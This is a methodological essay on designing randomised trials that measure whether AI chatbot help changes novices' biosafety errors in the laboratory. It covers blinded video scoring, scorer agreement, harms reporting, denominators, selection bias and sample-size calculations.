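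Researchers should also report each type of error separately. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023), a guideline on reporting harms in randomised trials, warns that investigators can obscure important harms by combining them with less important ones, such as migraine with headache.

### Instruments

No single instrument can detect everything on the list.

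| Instrument | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Live checklist | Acts anywhere in the room, with their context | Acts that happen while the observer is writing or looking elsewhere |
| Fixed video | Hand movements at the bench, which scorers can replay | Acts out of frame or behind the participant's body |
| Fluorescent tracer | Spread that nobody noticed | When the spread happened, and whether microbes would have survived |
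| Surface swabs | Live bacteria on benches, handles and phones | Bacteria that someone has since wiped away; who left them on a shared surface |
| Tests on submitted cultures | Unwanted organisms in the sample | Contamination of people and surfaces; flasks that participants threw away |
| Safety-officer log | Acts serious enough for an officer to step in | Errors that officers let pass or did not see |
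| Staged spill | How each participant responds to the same event | How often participants cause spills themselves |

Fixed-camera video should probably be the main way to record errors, because most of the errors on the list are visible acts and scorers can replay any they are unsure about. The trial would still need a live observer for the sink, the door and the waste area, where one camera is unlikely to capture everything.

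How researchers organise the room affects what they can measure. *Internal audits as a tool to assess the compliance with biosecurity rules* describes a checklist used during two BSL-2 virology classes, each lasting two hours, at a veterinary faculty. The auditors scored behaviour for each of the 14 students, but waste management only once, for the laboratory as a whole. A single score is reasonable for a faculty checking whether its classes are well run, but not enough for a trial, because researchers couldn't tell which participants put their waste in the wrong place. If every workstation had its own numbered bins, staff could check them after each session and link any error to a person.

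Swabs of shared surfaces have a similar problem, because staff who find the trial's *E. coli* on a door handle cannot tell who carried it there. If participants used separate workstations and kept the same phone throughout, staff could usually trace bacteria on either to one person. Staff would also need to clean and swab the surfaces before each session, so that they do not attribute bacteria from an earlier session to the wrong participant.

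A glowing tracer liquid could interfere with any task that scientists score by fluorescence, such as when Hong and colleagues checked how many cells glowed green. Staff could avoid this by using the tracer in a separate exercise, such as taking off gloves after handling a coated tube.

Staff should test cell cultures before handing them out and again when participants submit them. They should also collect discarded flasks, since a trial that tests only submitted cultures would leave out many of the worst ones. Testing too early can also miss errors. Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial that looked for a dangerous reaction to the drug heparin during the first five days after surgery, although the reaction occurs five to 14 days after treatment starts. A test on the day bacteria enter a flask may not detect them, so staff should keep part of each sample and test it again later.

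A **staged spill** is useful because accidental spills happen to only some participants and may be too rare to compare. At a set point in the trial, a staff member following a script knocks over a tube of dyed, harmless liquid at each participant's bench. Scorers then record whether the participant warns the people nearby, uses disinfectant, leaves it on long enough, puts the waste in the right place and reports the spill. They should also record how long the participant takes to begin, because someone who stops to ask a chatbot might clean up more thoroughly but leave the liquid on the bench two minutes longer.

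Participants may warn each other about the exercise. Hong and colleagues ran separate morning and afternoon sessions, so in a trial like theirs the morning group could warn the afternoon group. Running the exercise in both arms at the same time would at least make any warning equally likely to reach each arm.

### Scoring without knowing the arm

An observer who expects chatbots to cause errors may be quicker to see them in the AI arm. Hong and colleagues avoided this bias when they scored finished samples, but they could not have avoided it with ordinary observers. The arms worked in separate rooms, so any observer in the room would have known which arm they were watching.

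Participants will always know whether they have a chatbot. As Junqueira and colleagues point out, the people who assess harms can sometimes remain unaware even when participants can't. One way to achieve this is to have people score video that hides both the screens and the room:

1. Staff furnish the two rooms identically and give everyone the same coats, gloves and devices.
2. Each camera shows the participant's upper body and bench, with the laptop screen out of view. It records no sound, since a participant might read an answer aloud.
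3. Software cuts the video into short clips, removes the dates and mixes clips from both arms.
4. Scorers apply the error list to each clip and then guess which arm it came from.

Scorers' guesses about which arm each clip came from show how well the masking worked. With equal numbers of clips from each arm, scorers who can't tell the arms apart should be right about half the time. If they are right 80% of the time, something in the picture reveals the arm.

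Phones are the most likely way for scorers to find out which arm a participant is in. Participants in both arms might look things up on a phone, but those with a chatbot have more reason to photograph their flasks. Hiding the phone from scorers would solve this problem, but it would also hide phone contact, one of the errors that AI help seems most likely to increase. It would be better for one team to score phone contact and a second team to score everything else from clips that don't show phones. The first team would often guess the arm correctly, so its results would be weaker evidence, but this bias would not affect the scores for other errors.

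Safety officers have to be in the room to do their job, rather than watching masked video, so they will know which arm of the trial they are observing. Rotating the same officers between rooms on a fixed schedule would prevent one strict officer from making one arm look worse, but it would not remove a bias that all the officers shared.

Swabs and culture tests are much easier to score fairly because staff can give them coded labels and send them to a technician who has never seen either room.

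### Checking that scorers agree

Before the trial starts, two people should score the same clips independently. Suppose that they watch 100 clips and look for any contact between a used glove and the face:

| | Second scorer: error | Second scorer: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First scorer: error** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **First scorer: no error** | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

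They agree on 90 clips, so their agreement is 0.90. That sounds excellent, but most clips contain no error, and two people who usually answer "no" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that one would expect if each person flagged the same number of clips at random:

- Each scorer flags 20% of clips, so by chance both would flag 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of them.
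- Each passes over 80%, so by chance both would pass over 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.
- Expected agreement is therefore 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68.
- Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Statisticians often call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but this is only a convention. In this example, the scorers agreed on only 15 of the 25 clips that at least one of them flagged.

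The correction for chance agreement matters because a useless scorer can have high raw agreement. If the second scorer marked every clip "no error" without watching, the two would still agree on 80 of the 100 clips, but kappa would be zero.

Kappa also tends to fall when errors are rare. If both scorers flag only two clips, both pass over 88, and they split the other ten evenly as before, their agreement is still 0.90, but kappa drops to about 0.23. A low kappa for a rare error may therefore reflect too few examples in the sample rather than careless scorers. Researchers can make the test more informative by adding clips in which actors make the rare errors on purpose.

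Another advantage of acted clips is that the researchers know which errors each clip contains. Two scorers can agree perfectly and both be wrong, for example if the camera angle hides a wrist from both of them. If the scorers miss six of 20 acted errors, the trial's counts will probably be too low.

When scorers disagree, they should discuss why, and the researchers should tighten the definition before the trial begins. The researchers should also have two people score some of the clips from the trial itself, and calculate agreement separately for each arm. If people with chatbots often hold a phone in front of their hands, scorers may miss more errors in that arm and make it look safer than it is.

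### Deciding what happened and reporting it

Several methods may detect the same event. If a participant drops a tube, the camera records it, an officer writes it down and a swab finds bacteria on the floor the next morning. A small committee should count this as one spill, not three, and settle cases where scorers disagreed. It could resemble the independent three-person committee in Hong and colleagues' trial, which decided, without knowing which arm participants were in, who had attended enough sessions to count in one of the analyses.

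The committee should see the clips, swab results and officers' notes with the trial arm's label removed. The chat transcripts should be withheld from it because they could add events only to the AI arm's count. Once the committee has settled the counts, other researchers can use the transcripts to investigate whether bad advice contributed to an error.

An event should stay in the count even if the chatbot does not seem to have caused it. Junqueira and colleagues recommend reporting all harms, not only those that investigators attribute to the treatment, because causes are hard to judge and investigators may be biased. Random assignment already provides a fair comparison between the arms. If AI help makes people hurry, the AI arm may have more dropped flasks even though no single answer caused any of them.

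In the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current general standard for reporting trials, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to explain how they defined and assessed harms (item 15, new in this version) and to report all harms or unintended events in each group (item 27). Both items apply directly to safety errors in a trial with harmless materials. Most of these errors injure nobody, so they might not strictly count as harms, but they are unintended events and the trial was set up to count them.

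Junqueira and colleagues add several details that suit laboratory errors well:

- **How staff looked for events.** A checklist that staff apply to everyone is a systematic assessment. Waiting for participants to mention a splash is non-systematic. The two belong in separate tables, because only the first gives a sound basis for comparing the arms.
- **Repeated events.** The number of people with at least one event can hide large differences. If 40 people in each arm touch their faces with used gloves, but those in one arm do it once and those in the other do it five times, the arms differ by 160 errors.
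- **Zero events.** Researchers should state that they looked for an event and found none, so that readers don't have to guess what silence means.
- **Absolute and relative differences.** In a drug trial that the guideline uses as an example, 31 of 4,717 people on the drug and 55 of 4,715 on placebo had a severe drop in blood sugar. The drug group had only 56% of the placebo group's risk, but the absolute difference was half a percentage point.
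- **People who leave.** Trials often lack data on participants who stopped because of a harm. If staff remove someone for unsafe work, the report should say so, give the arm and include that person's errors up to that point.

A safety trial should also contact participants a few weeks after the final session, in case someone has since become ill or remembered a splash that they had not reported. Hong and colleagues ended follow-up on the last day of laboratory work, which was sensible for a trial that scored finished tasks.

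Endorsing these guidelines won't guarantee a good report. Junqueira and colleagues reviewed research covering 522 trials and found that 9% to 69% of trials reported any given item in the previous version of the harms guideline. Reporting had improved only slightly since that version appeared. Hopewell and colleagues say their checklist does not cover how to design or run a trial, so researchers could follow it perfectly and still have a poor way of detecting spills, although readers would be able to see that weakness.

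### When an officer has to step in

Safety officers have to step in before a participant gets hurt, even if doing so changes the data. The best solution is to count the intervention as an outcome. If an officer grabs a participant's wrist to stop them touching their face, the log records an interrupted critical error, along with the time and what the officer saw and said. Scorers can then check the log against the video.

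The rule for intervening that Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend can be unusually permissive when the materials are harmless. Officers must still stop anything that could cause an injury, such as reaching towards a moving centrifuge or mishandling a needle. But if a participant touches their face with a glove that carries only harmless *E. coli*, an officer could record the error and say nothing until the session ends. This avoids teaching the participant partway through the measurement.

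One reason to use hamster cells is that an officer could hardly ignore lapses with the human cells in the 2025 trial, which belonged to Risk Group 2.

If nobody corrects participants during the trial, they may leave with bad habits. The researchers should give every participant individual feedback after the last measurement, and should not let anyone use the trial as evidence of competence to work with hazardous organisms.

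Interrupted errors aren't fully comparable with completed ones. A safety officer who stops someone from pouring a culture down the sink also prevents whatever that person would have done next, and the warning may make them more careful for weeks. The main analysis could count interrupted and completed errors together. A second analysis could count each person's errors only up to the first time an officer intervened, to see whether the officers' corrections changed the result.

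### Training, observation and harmless materials

Safety training and being watched will lower the error rates in both arms. The trial could therefore show, for example, that AI help reduces errors by a fifth in a supervised laboratory, but it could not show how many errors people make in a garage.

Training could also hide a benefit of AI by teaching everyone what a chatbot would have told them. Researchers could test this by randomly giving half of each arm full safety training and the other half only what they need to avoid real injuries. Limiting training would be hard to justify with hazardous organisms but may be acceptable with harmless ones. If AI help reduced errors only among people with less training, the finding would be especially relevant to newcomers who have no instructor.

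Being filmed probably suppresses some errors more than others. Participants will be more likely to wash their hands on camera if they know they should, but they will go on touching their phones if they don't realize that phones can carry bacteria. Swabs can provide a partial check because participants pay less attention to them. If the video shows almost no phone contact but swabs find large amounts of the trial's *E. coli* on the phones, the cameras are missing some of the contact or people are behaving differently out of view.

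Participants may take less care when they know the materials are harmless, and the chatbot could make this worse in the AI arm. A participant might ask it whether the strain is dangerous, learn that it isn't, and stop wearing goggles. Scorers would then record more errors in the AI arm even though the chatbot had answered correctly.

Researchers can tell everyone at the start that the strain is harmless, that the trial measures how people would handle a hazardous one, and that BSL-2 rules apply regardless. They should not pretend that the bacteria are dangerous. They could also give participants in the AI arm the same statement to paste into the chatbot. If the chatbot still advises people to ignore the rules, the resulting errors are a fair finding.

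How participants are paid can also affect how careful they are. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. In a safety trial, a bonus for finishing tasks could encourage people to rush, and a bonus for avoiding errors could encourage them to hide mistakes. Paying only for attendance would avoid both incentives.

### Cost, consent and publication

Filming all the laboratory work in a trial would be expensive. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and scoring video of all 22,000 hours of its laboratory work would have cost about $1.8 million more if two people had each watched it at normal speed for $40 an hour.

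Scoring a sample would be far cheaper. If software randomly selected half an hour of each participant's bench work per week, 153 participants would produce 612 hours of video over eight weeks. Two scorers would cost about $49,000 at the same rate, which is less than 3% of the trial's budget, although cameras, swabs and extra staff would add to the cost. Sampling would miss most rare events, so the researchers should also review the video around every officer intervention, reported spill and unexpected swab result. They should report those events separately, because only the random sample can provide an unbiased error rate.

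The extra work may be harder to staff than to fund. In the post for METR, Righetti argues that finding skilled people, especially in operations, is a bigger obstacle to such trials than finding money. He also notes that most of the costs are fixed. Adding safety measurements to a trial that has already recruited participants and equipped a laboratory would therefore be much cheaper than running a separate trial.

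Video also affects privacy. Blurring faces would protect people's identities, but scorers need to see whether a glove touches a face, so the blurring has to leave the outline of the head visible. The consent form should tell participants who will watch the recordings, how long the researchers will keep them, what will happen to the recordings if a participant withdraws, and who else could see a record of someone's errors. Participants in the Los Alamos pilot worked for the laboratory, and people in that position could reasonably worry that a manager would learn how often they forgot to wash their hands. The researchers can promise to keep ordinary errors confidential, but not incidents that the laboratory's rules require them to report.

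The consent form can influence the results, because participants who see a list of every error that scorers will count will learn to avoid those errors. The form could instead say that staff will record how people handle materials and respond to unexpected events, including some that staff have arranged. This prepares participants for a staged spill without revealing when it will happen, and staff can explain the details afterwards. An ethics board should decide whether that is enough disclosure. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend formal ethics review for uplift studies even when the law doesn't require it.

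The researchers should publish the error definitions, the agreement between scorers and the counts for each arm, none of which would help someone make a weapon. Junqueira and colleagues say that trials should ideally also release anonymous data for each participant, and a table of coded events could do this without any video. Chat transcripts and recordings need more caution because they could show which advice helped a novice get past a difficult step. This applies even when a trial uses harmless materials, since some of the techniques also apply to dangerous organisms.

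Someone has to decide what to withhold from publication. For the 2025 trial, an advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders were represented on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. The funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run. But developers would have a stake in a result showing that chatbots make laboratory work more dangerous, so the researchers should commit in advance to publishing the safety-error counts for both arms.

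## Counting errors fairly: denominators, rare events and sample size

A count of safety errors means little without a denominator. Even when researchers score the same recordings perfectly, their choice of denominator can determine whether AI help appears to make novices safer or more dangerous.

### One trial, four error rates

Take an invented trial with 100 people in each arm and one risky step, such as opening a tube of live culture. With only the internet, 40 people get as far as the step, try it three times each and make an error on 10% of attempts. With AI, 60 people get that far, also try three times each, and make an error on 8% of attempts. The expected numbers of errors are:

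- **Internet only:** 40 × 3 × 0.10 = 12
- **AI plus internet:** 60 × 3 × 0.08 = 14.4

With AI, 1.5 times as many people reach the step, so the total number of errors rises by a fifth even though the error rate per attempt falls by a fifth (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). To leave the total unchanged, AI would have to cut the error rate from 10% to 6.7%.

The length of an attempt and the number of successes give two more rates. Suppose that an attempt takes an hour with the internet and 45 minutes with AI, and that 20 people succeed with the internet and 36 with AI.

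| Errors per | Internet only | With AI | Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person assigned to the arm | 0.12 | 0.144 | +20% | If we give novices a chatbot, will they make more errors in total? |
| Attempt | 0.10 | 0.08 | −20% | How safely do people carry out the step each time they try it? |
| Hour of work | 0.10 | 0.107 | +7% | How many errors should a safety officer expect in an hour of this work? |
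| Success | 0.60 | 0.40 | −33% | How many errors accompany each finished sample? |

Errors per success is the easiest measure to misread, because it can fall even when an arm makes more errors, if the arm also finishes enough extra samples. It is also unstable when few people succeed. Only four people in the AI arm of the 2025 trial finished the core sequence, so a fifth finisher would have cut that arm's errors per success by 20% even if the total number of errors had stayed the same.

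Needle injuries in hospitals present the same problem. McCormick, Meisch and colleagues (1991), in *Epidemiology of hospital sharps injuries*, found that staff who specialised in drawing blood had only one injury per 26,871 draws. But because each of them drew blood thousands of times a year, they had 407 injuries a year per 1,000 workers, more than twice the hospital-wide figure of 187. Nurses had two-thirds of all injuries, so either nurses or the blood-drawing staff could be the group that most needs help, depending on the measure.

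Equipment rankings can also change with the denominator. In *Rates of Needle-Stick Injury Caused by Various Devices in a University Hospital*, ordinary disposable syringes caused 35% of 326 injuries, more than any other device, but had the lowest rate per device purchased (6.9 per 100,000). Needles with built-in protection are perhaps the closest parallel to AI help. In *Safety devices do not eliminate all injuries*, the injury researcher Janine Jagger predicted that injuries from these devices would increase as hospitals used more of them, though she hoped there would be fewer per device.

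A denominator that is easy to count can be a poor choice. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health (2016) sensibly advises considering both the number and the rate of sharps injuries, but it calculates the rate per licensed hospital bed, and the number of beds is only loosely related to how many needles people handle. A laboratory trial can do better by counting opportunities for error, the times when a given error could occur. For failing to wash hands, that might be each time a participant takes off gloves after live work.

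Careful participants can create more opportunities for error. A participant who changes gloves six times and forgets to wash their hands after one change has an error rate of 17%, while one who wears the same dirty pair all session and washes at the end has a rate of zero. Scorers should therefore report the number of opportunities in each arm alongside the error rate.

Errors per person should be the main measure in a trial of AI help, with errors per attempt or opportunity second. Errors per person captures the full effect of giving people a chatbot, including the extra work they take on, while errors per attempt or opportunity helps to explain the result. In the invented trial, a developer who saw only the total might try to improve the chatbot's safety advice, even though the advice was already working and the increase in errors came from the 20 extra people who started.

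### Selection into later tasks

Selection bias is a more serious problem for errors per attempt than its narrower scope. Random assignment makes the two groups of 100 alike on average, but not the 40 and the 60 who reach the risky step, because the chatbot influenced who got there.

Suppose that the 60 in the AI arm consist of 40 people who would have reached the step anyway and 20 who reached it only because of the chatbot. The overall error rate of 8% then fits very different accounts of what AI did:

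| | The 40 who would have started anyway | The extra 20 | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes nobody's technique | 10% | 4% | 8% |
| AI improves technique | 6% | 12% | 8% |

In the top row, the extra 20 are careful people who would not have started without the chatbot's encouragement. They lower the average, so AI appears to help even though it changed nobody's technique. In the bottom row, the extra 20 are clumsier than the rest, so the average shows only half of a large improvement. More data on the 60 would not settle which account is right, because nobody can tell which of them would have started without AI.

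Error rates on individual tasks would be hard to compare between arms in any trial that resembled the one in 2025. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly estimate AI's effect on individual tasks, because participants chose which tasks to attempt and some tasks had prerequisites. For example, participants had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production. Fifty-three people in the AI arm and 42 in the internet arm completed cell culture, so a comparison of spills during virus production would have started from two differently selected groups.

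The people who got through also appear to have been atypical. In the same trial, a participant who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. It seems plausible that reasoning ability also affects how safely people work, though nobody has tested this here. If it does, the selection would distort error rates in the next task.

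The simplest remedy is to count errors over everyone assigned to each arm, including people who never start the step and so make no errors in it. This preserves the randomized comparison, but people who leave the trial need careful handling. Hong and colleagues counted them as not having completed the tasks, which is a cautious assumption when the outcome is success. When the outcome is errors, it is generous to assume that people who left made no more of them. If AI help drove away the clumsiest people in the first week, the AI arm would look safer because they had left. Researchers should report attendance in each arm and check whether the result holds under less generous assumptions, such as that people who left would have kept making errors at their previous rate.

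Researchers can also have every participant start each segment, whether or not they finished the one before. On the morning of the virus segment, staff would give everyone the same healthy cells. All 100 people in each arm could then make an error in that segment, and the comparison between arms would still be randomized. The 2025 trial did this in part by supplying the plasmids for virus production.

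Supplying materials for a late step changes the question slightly, to how safely participants would handle that step if they all reached it, including many who would never have reached it on their own. A trial could let participants progress naturally for most of its length to measure the total number of errors, then supply materials in the final week to compare technique. Participants must also attempt the supplied segment, because the selection problem returns if half of one arm skips it.

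Statistical adjustment for experience or test scores is a weaker alternative because it removes only the differences researchers thought to measure, and carefulness is hard to measure in advance.

### What zero events can rule out

Suppose that nobody in an AI arm of 77 people has a serious exposure. The true risk could still be about 3.8% per person.

If each person has a chance *p* of an exposure, the chance that all 77 avoid one is (1 − *p*)⁷⁷. That chance is still 5% when *p* is 3.8%, so a run of 77 without an exposure is unusual but not extraordinary at that level of risk. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who report operations without complications approximate the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval as 3 divided by the number of patients, provided there are more than 30. Here 3/77 gives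 3.9%, close to the 3.8% calculated above.

An exposure rate of 3.8% would be serious outside the trial. Among 10,000 novices doing similar work for a similar time, 380 would be exposed. A trial would need about 300 people in an arm, with no exposures among them, to rule out a rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

The true rate may be far below this upper limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety guidance uses this rule to classify how common an unobserved side effect might be, which can make the side effect look more common than it is. A trial report would make the same mistake if it gave "up to 3.8%" as its estimate of the exposure rate.

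The calculation also assumes that staff would have noticed any exposure, and a count of zero rules out nothing if nobody looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a zero count to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they studied and for how long. If observers in the trial catch only half of exposures, the ceiling doubles to about 7.6%.

### Repeated sessions by the same person

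Participants in the 2025 trial attended an average of 37 sessions, which comes to 2,849 sessions for an arm of 77 people. Counting each session as a separate test of how safely novices work would exaggerate the evidence, because a person who forgets to wash their hands on Monday is more likely than other people to forget on Tuesday.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the total variation in errors that comes from lasting differences between people. If the ICC is 0, two sessions by the same person are no more alike than two sessions by different people. If it is 1, each person behaves identically every time, and watching them again adds nothing. For *m* sessions per person, the loss of information is:

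**Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC**

With 37 sessions per cluster and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 36 × 0.05 = 2.8. Dividing the 2,849 sessions by 2.8 gives an effective sample size of 1,018 independent sessions. Even this small ICC reduces the effective sample size by nearly two-thirds.

Ignoring the design effect would make confidence intervals only about 60% as wide as they should be. If AI made no difference to safety, an analysis that treated the sessions as independent would produce a "significant" difference about 24% of the time instead of 5%.

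Nobody has published an ICC for novices' safety errors, and the true value could be much higher than 0.05. When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, they assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and success at virus production. This is a different quantity, but if errors in different sessions were as closely related, the design effect would be 15.4 and the 2,849 sessions would be equivalent to 185 independent ones. The trial's results also suggest that lasting differences between people matter. The researchers compared four statistical models of task success, and the two that allowed for each participant's skill predicted the results clearly better than the other two.

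Recruiting more people therefore usually adds more information than watching the same people for longer. With an ICC of 0.05, doubling the number of participants doubles the information, while doubling each person's sessions from 37 to 74 adds only about 20%. At that ICC, one person's sessions can never provide more information than 20 independent sessions, however many that person attends.

People who share a room may also copy each other's habits, such as leaving used gloves on the bench, and then their errors are no longer independent either. The formula above doesn't correct for this. When each arm has its own room, as in 2025, a habit that spreads through one room can look exactly like an effect of AI. Using several smaller rooms per arm would help, if the budget allows.

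### How many participants a trial needs

The sample size depends mainly on how common the error is. The table gives the number of people needed per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), using a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. The outcome is whether a person makes the error at least once during the trial, so each person counts once and the design effect for repeated sessions does not apply.

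| Share of people who make the error in each arm | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | About 2,320 |
| 5% and 10% | About 435 |
| 30% and 50% | About 93 |
| 25% and 50% | About 58 |

The standard formula behind these figures is:

***n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in the two arms and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

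A trial with 77 people per arm would have about a 22% chance of detecting a rise in an error rate from 5% to 10%, and about a 72% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50%. Such a trial could provide some information about common errors, but it would probably miss even a doubling of uncommon ones.

These calculations also need a guess at the error rate without AI, and such guesses can be badly wrong. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power with a one-sided test, but far fewer people finished the core sequence than they expected. They calculate that, at the actual completion rate in the internet arm, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters also guessed too high, at 12% for the internet arm and 27% for the AI arm. Researchers have even less information about safety errors, so they should run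 a pilot to estimate both the error rates and the ICC before choosing a sample size.

Frequent errors can be studied with far fewer participants. If almost everyone makes an error at some point, researchers can count how many times each person makes it instead of recording only whether they made it. For example, if participants touch their faces with used gloves about once per session and the ICC is 0.05, a trial with 77 people per arm could detect a change of roughly 13% in either direction.

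Testing many types of error separately makes a false alarm more likely. With seven types and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is about 30% if the tests are independent. Researchers should name one main comparison in advance and present the rest as supporting evidence.

### Whether minor errors predict serious accidents

Counting frequent minor errors gives a trial more statistical power than counting rare serious ones. But people care about infections and escapes, and a drop in minor errors might not prevent any.

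Herbert Heinrich worked for an insurance company and studied industrial accident reports in the 1930s. He proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody, as *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* recounts. Safety managers draw this ratio as a triangle or pyramid, and many have concluded that shrinking the base will shrink the top. *Can the Heinrich ratio be used to predict harm from medication errors?* explains that a fixed ratio would be convenient because researchers could measure the frequent harmless errors before and after a change, then work out how much rare serious harm the change had prevented.

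Some of the best evidence for the pyramid comes from US mines. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and found that a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. The right-hand column below adjusts for hours worked and the other types of event.

| One extra event in a year | Odds of a fatal accident the next year | After adjustment |
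|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | × 1.19 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

Much of the raw association seems to arise because mines with more hours of work have more accidents of every kind, which is the denominator problem again. A small link between near misses and deaths remains after adjustment. The evidence for the triangle is weaker, because injuries without lost days predicted deaths slightly better than injuries with lost days. Yorio and Moore found a more regular pattern when they regrouped the mines by total days lost, but they had tried various groupings and kept those that separated the effects most clearly, which would tend to produce one.

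Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) used the same data in *Heinrich Revisited* to advise mining companies. They calculated that about 83 near misses have the same effect on the risk of a death as one permanently disabling injury. They seem to have divided 6.63 by 0.08, but the effects in this kind of model multiply, so the answer should be about 25. A laboratory trial that weights errors by severity would need to avoid the same mistake.

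Their breakdown of causes is more useful here, and it counts against the pyramid. Roof falls accounted for 73% of near misses but only 9% of deaths, so preventing every roof fall would have removed most of the near misses but few of the deaths. Powered haulage, which includes vehicles and conveyors, accounted for 29% of deaths and 0.4% of near misses. Part of the contrast comes from the reporting rules, which require mines to report an unplanned roof fall even if nobody is hurt, but not a truck that nearly hits someone. A laboratory trial could easily have the same flaw if its checklist consisted mostly of errors that are easy to film.

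*Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* (2008) argues against a fixed ratio. The proportions of minor, moderate and severe outcomes varied greatly among studies of medication errors and emergency department visits, and they changed systematically in UK road accident data. The paper concludes that reducing minor incidents will not inevitably reduce major ones in proportion. This is compatible with the mining results, because minor and serious accidents can be related without a constant ratio. Yorio and Moore also cite studies that disagree about whether minor and serious accidents have the same causes.

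Researchers running a trial of AI help can treat minor errors as a stand-in for harm only if a change that reduces those errors also reduces harm. Neither side's evidence quite shows this. The mining study shows that mines with more near misses tend to have more deaths later, but not that a change which reduces near misses will also reduce deaths.

Some critics object to counting errors at all. Dekker, in *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners*, argues that error counts create an illusion of control and may offer neither real insight nor a way to make work safer. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports the safety specialist Manuele's related complaint that Heinrich's attribution of 88% of accidents to unsafe acts directs attention to workers instead of the system they work in. These are good reasons not to blame a novice for touching a phone when the trial's design requires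 one at the bench, but weaker reasons not to count errors in a randomised trial. Both arms have the same benches and rules, so the difference between their counts measures what the chatbot changed.

Trials should still measure frequent errors, because otherwise they would usually teach us nothing. But they should choose errors with a known route to harm, such as touching the face with a used glove. Keeping the severity grades separate would prevent a large drop in minor errors from hiding a rise in more serious ones. Researchers who convert a 20% drop in minor errors into a 20% drop in infections are assuming a fixed ratio between the two, which the evidence does not support.

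### Reporting success and safety together

A trial that measures both success and safety should show how they combine in the same people. Here is an invented result with 100 people in each arm, where "unsafe" means that the person made at least one critical error:

| | No critical error | At least one critical error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded** | Internet 30, AI 33 | Internet 10, AI 22 | Internet 40, AI 55 |
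| **Did not succeed** | Internet 45, AI 35 | Internet 15, AI 10 | Internet 60, AI 45 |
| **Total** | Internet 75, AI 68 | Internet 25, AI 32 | 100 per arm |

The AI arm has 15 more successes, but 12 of those 15 involved unsafe work. Separate totals for success and safety would not show this. The AI arm also has fewer people who failed and worked unsafely, so AI may have helped some people succeed without making their work safer.

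Comparing error rates only among those who succeeded (25% with the internet and 40% with AI) would be a mistake. The chatbot affected who succeeded, so this comparison has the same selection problem as comparing only those who reach a later task. All percentages in the main analysis should use 100 as the denominator.

Combining the results into one score, such as the number of people who succeeded safely, would put someone who gave up on the first day in the same category as someone who poured a live culture down the sink. A more basic problem is that readers will disagree about whether success should raise or lower the score, because success is welcome in teaching but a threat in a study of misuse.

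The researchers should instead register a rule for mixed results before the trial begins. It could use the difference between arms in the share of people who make a critical error, with its 95% confidence interval, and a margin for the largest increase that they would consider tolerable. For a margin of 10 percentage points, the rule might be:

1. If the whole interval is above zero, report that AI increased critical errors, whatever happened to success or minor errors.
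2. If the whole interval is below zero, report that AI reduced them.
3. If the interval includes zero and stays below 10 points, report that the trial found no clear difference and ruled out an increase of 10 points or more.
4. Otherwise, report that the effect on critical errors is unresolved, and do not describe AI help as safe.
5. In every case, give the result for success in the same sentence. If errors per person and errors per attempt point in opposite directions, lead with errors per person and report both.

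In the invented result, the share of people with a critical error is 7 percentage points higher in the AI arm, with an interval from about 6 points lower to 20 points higher. The fourth line applies, so the summary would read, "AI help raised success by 15 percentage points, and its effect on critical errors is unresolved."

A small trial will often end this way. If a quarter of people in both arms make a critical error and AI truly makes no difference, ruling out an increase of 10 percentage points with 80% power takes about 295 people per arm. Ruling out an increase of 5 points takes about 1,180. The researchers should set the margin at the largest increase in critical errors that would be acceptable, and say so if they can't afford a trial large enough to test it. Widening the margin to fit the budget would make the rule easy to satisfy and nearly worthless.
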